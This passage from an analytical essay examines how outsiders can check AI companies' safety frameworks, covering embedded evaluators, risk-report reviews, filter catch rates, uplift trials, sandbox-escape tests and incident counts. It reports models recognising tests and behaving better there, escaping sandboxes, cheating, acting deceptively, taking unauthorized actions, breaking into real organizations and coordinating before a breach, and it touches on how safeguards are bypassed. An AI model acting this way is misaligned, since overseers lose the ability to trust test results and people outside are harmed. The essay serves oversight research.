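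Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend stating the conditions under which each finding holds and letting the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, auditors might find that a filter blocked 98% of a set of dangerous requests on one version of a model. When the company replaces the model, that finding should no longer count until someone repeats the test.

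The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are infrequent, given that Anthropic issued five editions of its policy in 2026 alone. But they have an advantage over testing a single model just before its release, which was most of what outsiders did until recently, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than such pre-release tests for risks from misalignment.

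### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have acted before the law required them to. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes, but it can require narrow redactions.

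OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI had used outside testers since GPT-4, but they mostly measured what a model could do, which doesn't establish whether the company followed its own rules afterwards.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can do to their report |
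|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Veto it or redact it |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever is within each assessor's scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, since the team can look at the whole company and doesn't have to rely on documents prepared for it. At OpenAI, much depends on each assessor's scope. An assessor whose scope covers only one model's behavior can't report that the company ignored a threshold, however good the access is.

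Preparing material for outside reviewers can uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found test runs that its own search had missed. Those runs led it to a fourth case of a model breaking into a real system.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent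 as financial auditors.

People also move between the two organizations. Two weeks after leaving Anthropic, Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he would soon join METR. A former insider knows where to look, and Benton openly criticizes the whole industry, including Anthropic. But he may also have to judge his friends' work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves in either direction.

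METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. This limits its financial dependence on the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, but it has a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

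The most serious of these objections is that Anthropic could end the arrangement if METR reported something very damaging, and both sides know it. Anthropic compares its new evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The Illinois audits could be better in this respect, even if the auditors see less, because a company can't cancel an audit that the law requires. That advantage shrinks if companies can choose a lenient auditor, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement and a public body to oversee the auditors.

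### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, and its findings are the best public evidence of what such checks reveal. The first of the two reports covering Anthropic's models as a whole, published in February 2026, argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

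Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

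The second report, published in August and covering the period to July, raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's argument, not whether its staff had followed the policy. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

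Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

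How much weight the report's conclusion deserves depends on how likely the report is to detect a high risk. Suppose that before reading the report, an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, or odds of 4 to 1. If the risk really is low, there is a 95% chance that the report will conclude that it is. The numbers here and below are invented.

If a reader is already 80% sure that a company's risk is low, how much a report should reassure her depends on its methods. Assume that the report would call the risk low 95% of the time when it is low. With sensitive methods, it would wrongly call a higher risk low only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5, so her odds rise to 38 to 1 and she can be 97% sure that the risk is low. With insensitive methods, it might call a higher risk low 70% of the time. The ratio is then only 0.95 / 0.7, or about 1.36, so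 a report that could have the same wording and length would raise her confidence only to 84%.

The methods may be insensitive because a model that recognizes a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In March, METR (2026) questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests on an earlier model, partly for this reason. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. But Anthropic did raise its own estimate from "very low" to "low", so its methods can produce at least mildly unfavorable results.

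METR's agreement is useful evidence about the models but hardly any evidence about the framework. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk will be low whether the company's framework is excellent or useless. The agreement also becomes less reassuring as the models improve, and they are improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

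METR had far more access for that assessment and could test whether Anthropic had applied a threshold correctly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

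An outsider reading published documents would miss a disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold. The disagreement between Anthropic and METR shows that a company and a competent reviewer can interpret the same threshold differently when it matters. It doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its policy, because the evidence was open to more than one interpretation and METR said only that a crossing was plausible.

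Readers can't settle the disagreement for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The light review in October had no redactions and the deeper one in November had many, as one would expect when an evaluator sees more confidential information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence means.

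### When the company rewrites the promise

A company can also change a promise instead of breaking it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The difference between the old and current policies is clearest for a model whose protections are not yet good enough.

| Situation | 2025 policy | Policy in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model | Stop | Delay as needed |
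| Competitors have a similar model, or may soon | Stop | No commitment to stop |

The second row now describes the usual situation, since several companies release models of similar ability within months of one another. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any case that relies heavily on the risks rivals impose. Even so, Anthropic could release a model in 2026 that its 2025 policy would have forbidden, and an auditor would correctly report that it had followed the policy in force at the time.

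Anthropic justified the change by citing the risk that less careful rivals would set the pace. Amodei has since defended it as necessary for flexibility, when replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if its models are among the best.

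This could be right. If a pause by Anthropic only sent its customers to a less careful company, the old promise might have increased risk. But the argument relies on a prediction about rivals that nobody can check in advance, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer. Every other frontier company can make the same argument, and if they all do, each can cite the others as a reason never to stop.

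Revising a policy in public is still better than quietly breaking it. Anyone can see from Anthropic's change log that it removed the promise, and when. But a compliance rate doesn't show the change. An assessor should judge each major decision twice, against the version in force at the time and the one in force a year earlier. If a release passes the new version but fails the old one, she should report both results and examine the reason for the revision.

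Anyone checking compliance also needs to know which document the company followed. Calvin objects that Anthropic created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this second framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends it on grounds of flexibility. A report that Anthropic followed "its framework" could refer to either document.

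### Decisions that cost something

Promises are easy to make, so careless companies will make them too. Suppose 90% of companies that put safety ahead of a release publish a promise to hold back dangerous models, and 75% of other companies do too. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so an assessor who gave a company a 50% chance of putting safety first should raise that to about 55% after seeing its promise. Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence, because the company loses revenue and may lose its lead.

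In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

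Suppose a company that puts safety first would shelve such a model half of the time, and a careless one only 5% of the time. Shelving is then 10 times as likely if the company puts safety first, so an assessor who was 50% confident that it does should become 91% confident. But customers would also notice deception and wandering off task, so a careless company might shelve the model just to avoid selling a bad product. If it would do so 25% of the time, shelving is only twice as likely from a company that puts safety first, and the assessor's confidence should rise only to 67%.

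OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious that autumn. In July, one of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. After an embarrassment like the break-in, even a company with little interest in safety might hold back a model that strayed beyond its instructions.

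The decision is even harder to credit to OpenAI's published framework. The April 2025 edition sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but has no equivalent threshold for how often a model deceives people. Jain referred to the company's standards in alignment tests, and the public reports don't link the decision to any threshold in the framework. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so a new rule may have played a part, but an internal standard is more likely on the available evidence.

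In that case, OpenAI probably would have shelved the model without the framework, so the framework didn't cause the decision. The decision also gives an assessor reason to doubt that the framework fully describes how OpenAI decides. An internal standard can be stricter than a published one and do more good. But outsiders can't see when the company relaxes it, and a law that makes a company follow its published framework may not cover the internal standard.

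In his reply to Calvin, Amodei gives a longer list of decisions that required sacrifices. He cites Anthropic's strong filters against biological misuse, its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions required sacrifices but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Amodei is also the company's chief executive, and he chose what to put on the list. A fairer sample would include every model that crossed a threshold or failed a safety test, along with what the company did next. An evaluator with an employee's access could compile it.

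### Following a poor framework perfectly

Following a framework can reduce risk only as much as the framework's measures allow. Suppose a good framework would lower the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack by 2 in 10,000 if the company always followed it. If the company follows it half the time, the reduction might be about 1 in 10,000. It could be much smaller, because attackers keep trying and may try again in a month when the filters are down.

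Suppose another company sets its threshold for biological weapons so high that a model could help a novice make a pathogen long before crossing it. The company runs every test on schedule, reports the results accurately and never releases a model above the threshold without the required filters. An auditor with full access finds no violations. But the models that could help an attacker are all below the threshold, so the company releases them without filters, and its compliance does not reduce the risk.

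## Testing whether the safeguards hold

An auditor can confirm that a company has switched on the filters its framework requires, but finding out whether they would stop an attacker requires testing them. Before any harm occurs, researchers can measure how often a safeguard stops dangerous requests, how much skilled effort it takes to bypass, and how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

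### Blocked requests and hours of effort

A filter can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one, so a useful test reports a rate for each mistake. The total number of blocks doesn't show either rate. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of the model it also offers as Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 but said the safeguards were as robust as before.

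A filter can block far fewer requests and still give the same protection. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and the filter blocks 95 of those and 5,000 harmless ones, for a total of 5,095. If engineers eliminate 2,800 of the mistaken blocks, the total falls by 55%, but the filter still catches 95 dangerous requests. If the filter instead stopped catching dangerous requests altogether, the total would fall by less than 2%, and hardly anyone would notice. To learn the catch rate, testers have to send the filter requests that they already know are dangerous.

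Even a high catch rate may not stop someone who keeps trying. If a filter catches 98% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance per account falls to about 10%. An assessor should therefore check what the company does after a block as well as how often the filter catches dangerous requests.

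Real attempts to get past a safeguard aren't independent, because skilled people learn from their failures, so testers also measure how long experts need to find a method that works for a wide range of requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to get past the earlier model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later model's. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to get past would probably stop a lone novice, but not a well-funded group. Even the novice might get past it if someone else publishes the method.

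### Measuring help with a randomized trial

A filter prevents harm only if the model would otherwise have helped. The best way to measure that help is a randomized uplift trial. The organizers recruit people like the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to a group that can use the model or a control group that can't. Both groups attempt the same task, and the organizers compare how many succeed. Without random assignment, the people using the model might succeed more often because they were already more capable or determined.

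The trial of 153 novices whose result most forecasters got wrong is the largest published one on laboratory work in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. Everyone had the same equipment and goals, but no instructions, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them. The team registered its main outcome, completing all three core tasks, before the work began, so it couldn't choose a more striking one afterwards.

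Four people with models completed the core tasks, and five without them did. The usual summary is the risk ratio, one group's success rate divided by the other's:

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) = 0.79

Models reduced success by an estimated one-fifth, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio in about 95% of trials, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the estimated ratio to 1.18.

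The interval is so wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would therefore have found no significant difference about 95% of the time if models had no effect, and 64% of the time if they doubled the odds. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.64, or about 1.5, so an assessor who thought "no effect" and "doubled" equally likely should now put 60% on no effect. If she were comparing "no effect" with "tripled" instead, she should put 78% on no effect.

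The trial's other results suggest that models helped somewhat. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant among all participants. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people in the model group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, an attacker has no deadline, and someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time.

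### Standards for such trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether the model caused the difference, where else the result applies, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check it. It also offers a template for a properly limited claim. Filled in for this trial, the template would read roughly as follows:

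*Among people with almost no laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 models multiplied the rate of completing the core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks. Applying this to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence.*

The trial meets the standards for random assignment and advance registration well. It does less well on keeping the models fixed, because participants gained access to two new models partway through. Four people in the control group also admitted occasionally using AI tools, but excluding these people changed none of the conclusions.

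One guideline needs care when applied to catastrophic risk. Under it, researchers call a new effect well supported only if the p-value is below 0.005, where most fields accept 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model made no difference.) The stricter limit reduces false alarms, but it also makes a trial more likely to miss a real danger, and this trial was already likely to miss one. A regulator should focus more on the top of the confidence interval, which is the most help from the model that the trial has not ruled out. The guidelines also call for intervals and effect sizes, and they state that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

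### What the null result is worth now

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, which are now several generations old. A null result like theirs can stop applying when the next model is released. A positive result would have been more likely to still apply, because if an old model helps novices, a more capable one probably does too.

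The trial is still useful as a warning about written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on biology tasks done at a computer. The novices with models also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. Anyone who took these scores as a measure of laboratory success would have expected a large effect in the trial.

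The gap could narrow even if models don't improve, because people are likely to get better at using them. Zhang also found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices got less from the models than they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never gave a model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

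Trials are slow, so companies often ask people how much a model helped. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, which describes an exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one biology scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. Such answers are quick to collect and may be enough to show a large change between models. But they are opinions about what would have happened, and the laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust them. Over its eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

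### A good score and a bad outcome

Catch rates, expert hours and laboratory success are surrogate outcomes, which stand in for harm because they are easier to measure. Medicine's best-known warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress those beats, so doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s, expecting to save lives. CAST tested that expectation by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, so the treatment had worked in every patient as judged by the surrogate measure, suppression of irregular beats.

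Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about five extra deaths for every 100 patients treated. Irregular beats were indeed linked to death, but suppressing them didn't remove the danger, and the drugs probably caused fatal rhythms themselves.

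An AI safety score could fail in the same way. Suppose a company trains a model until it passes a test of good behavior, and the training mostly teaches the model to recognize tests. The score improves while behavior in ordinary use stays the same. If the company then gives the model more access because of the score, the risk goes up.

To treat a score as a valid surrogate, evaluators would first have to show that models with better scores cause less harm in use. That isn't enough, since the irregular heartbeats in CAST also predicted harm but weren't a valid surrogate. Evaluators would also have to show that when a company improves the score, harm falls by about as much as the score predicts, and that this holds for several different safeguards. They would have to keep checking this on new models, since a relationship found in models that can't recognize a test may disappear in models that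 can.

Nobody can check whether a drop in failures during testing carries over to real use for mass-casualty attacks, because there are too few attacks to compare. Researchers could check this for more common failures, such as an AI agent using a password without permission. They could measure the failure rate in testing and in monitored real work, change the training, and see whether both rates fall by a similar proportion.

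The evidence so far is discouraging. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But the same model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Resisting hidden instructions is a different skill from staying within bounds, so the first result was a poor guide to the second. After its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic also acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

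### Did Mythos 5.2 improve, or recognize the test?

Companies usually run AI agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Anthropic's test, Siren, gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something that would help with the task outside it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that Anthropic now runs the test on new models before deployment. Yang (2026) adds in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, all inside a stronger one that protects real systems.

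Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures don't include every attempt to reach outside the sandbox. Yang explains that Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is found there, and using it without a reasonable claim to permission. The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they used what they found without a reasonable claim to permission in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

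The simplest explanation is that Anthropic trained the model to respect limits. The company thinks training examples and practice environments that involved boundaries may have helped, though it hasn't fully established the cause. The other explanation is evaluation awareness, meaning that the model may behave well mainly when it recognizes a test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. A low rate is about equally likely under both explanations, so the 3.1% can't help an assessor choose between them.

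For the second explanation to account for the whole drop from 39% to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognize the test in 92% of scenarios, assuming it never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't. A 39% rate in the remaining 8% of scenarios gives 3.1% overall. If it recognized the test in only 43% of scenarios, its rate in the others could be no higher than 5.4%, and most of the improvement would be real.

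Published estimates of recognition fall on both sides of that 92%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 in a different set of behavioral tests, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. That figure counts only cases in which the model's internal activity linked awareness to a choice it made. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is a much weaker criterion than acting on it, and neither figure comes from Siren.

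Evaluators can't tell how often a model suspects it is being tested by counting only the times it writes this down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always state its awareness, and it describes Mythos 5.1 as among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning text.

A better approach is to vary whether the model is told it is being tested and keep everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 11 November 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, using a task that gave models an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a test of behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so this result is a good reason to think that recognizing a test changes how Mythos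 5.2 behaves.

The experiment also gives some evidence that training worked, since Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the extra line. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covered only one task, chosen because it had given the most informative result before. The added line may also have hinted to the models that cheating was unwelcome.

In a more decisive experiment, researchers with access to the model's internals would weaken the activity that represents being in a test, a technique called steering, and then run the same scenarios again. The rate should stay near 3% if training explains the improvement, and climb toward 39% if awareness of the test explains it. The researchers would also need to repeat the scenarios with an unrelated change of the same size, because any interference might make the model behave worse. Apollo Research (2026) notes that testers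 used steering on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do it themselves.

A company could also check its agents without steering them, by monitoring their real work. Sandboxes sometimes have accidental flaws, and the company could record how often its agents use them. If Mythos 5.2 did so about as rarely as it did in Siren, there would be more reason to trust the test score. This check could still miss a model that waits for a good opportunity. UK AISI concedes that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its current methods might not catch this.

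Both explanations are probably partly right. Mythos 5.2 seems to behave better than Mythos 5, but its real rate of misbehavior could be well above 3.1%.

### Who or what put the safeguard there

If a trial like the one proposed for the Delphi panel found that switching on a model's filters halved novices' success rate, that would be strong evidence that the filters work, but not that the company added them because of its framework.

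Siren shows how hard it can be to tell whether a framework prompted a safeguard. Yang reports that describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions made models reach outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. That safeguard takes almost no effort to add, and any company whose agents had broken into other people's systems would want it. Anthropic says it added tests aimed at these behaviors after the real break-ins, so embarrassment over the break-ins explains the tests at least as well as the Responsible Scaling Policy does. Before crediting the policy, an assessor would need evidence that one of its thresholds or required reviews prompted the work. Researchers can't get that evidence through random assignment, as they can when testing filtered models on novices, because they can't decide by chance which companies have a framework.

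## Counting harms and near misses

A test of safeguards measures a proxy for harm. Counting the harm itself removes the need for a proxy, and researchers have managed to do this well for one use of AI, driverless taxis.

### Where counting works

Waymo runs driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same places. That is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer.

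Waymo did this analysis itself and profits from a good result. But it took the crashes from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can redo the calculation. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, ran a separate check on data up to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the description of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own, although Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

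Empty cars explain some of the difference. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo, so there were fewer people to injure. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

The comparison depends on four things that an assessor of safety frameworks doesn't have.

| What the comparison needs | Driverless taxis | Mass-casualty attacks with a model's help |
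|---|---|---|
| Frequent events | About 182 injury crashes | Few or none |
| Known exposure | 271.3 million miles | Nobody knows how many people try |
| A comparison group | Human drivers in the same places | Companies without frameworks differ in many other ways |
| A shared definition of harm | A crash that injures someone | No agreed minimum number of deaths |

Even car crash rates depend on what is counted. The average crash in American police data involves 1.8 vehicles. A researcher who counted crashes for human drivers but vehicles in crashes for Waymo would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

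Even Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that would make a clean record this unlikely:

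(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a risk could be when no harm has been observed. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, which gives an upper limit of 3 / 50 = 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers was about 0.022. Waymo's clean record was therefore compatible with its cars being nearly three times as deadly as human drivers.

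For companies, the natural unit is the company-year, one company operating for one year. If catastrophes occur at a steady rate r per company-year, the chance of none in T company-years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Three company-years without a catastrophe therefore show only that the rate is below about one per company-year. Showing that it is below 1% per company-year takes about 300 company-years, or 25 years for the twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025. If one catastrophe happened during that time, it would take about 474 company-years, or nearly 40 years.

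The effect of a framework is even harder to detect. If a framework cut the yearly risk from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, a study would need roughly 350,000 company-years with the framework and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

These limits are not estimates of the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, warns that the rule of three can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, but companies replace their models every few months. A year without recorded incidents in 2024 is weak evidence about a far more capable model from 2026, so an assessor can't simply combine data from different years.

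A record of no harm is also weaker evidence of safety if nobody looked carefully. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. This is fairly good evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents responded, but not if only 10% did.

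Everyone would notice a mass-casualty attack, but investigators might never find out that a model had helped. The attacker could have used a stolen copy or deleted the conversations. If investigators traced the help in only half of such cases, the upper limit would double to 6 / n.

Two companies with the same clean record can therefore deserve different treatment. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. Only one introduced the model through a randomized rollout and kept the records needed to check it, so only that hospital can defend continuing to use it.

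### When a fall in incidents means something

Assessors can get larger counts by including less serious incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Yearly totals still vary a good deal by chance.

Suppose a company has 10 incidents one year and 5 the next. If nothing had changed, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. Fifteen tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 about 30% of the time (p ≈ 0.3), so the fall could easily be luck. A fall from 40 to 20 is also 50%, but 60 tosses produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01).

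The coin-toss calculation works only if the company used its models equally in both years and looked equally hard for incidents, and if the incidents were independent of one another. These assumptions failed badly in a series of incidents at AI companies in 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case in August, and Google eventually confirmed three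 from May.

Including OpenAI's, that makes nine incidents, none of which was public before 21 July. At least five of them had happened by the end of May. A chart of public incidents would therefore show a sudden rise that summer, but much of it would reflect when incidents were disclosed rather than when they happened.

The count might have stayed lower without a search. Anthropic reached two of the first three organizations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had not known that the test machines were connected to the internet. Even a company that knows about an incident may not know how serious it was. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers later found that their models had used an internal message board to help one another before the breach.

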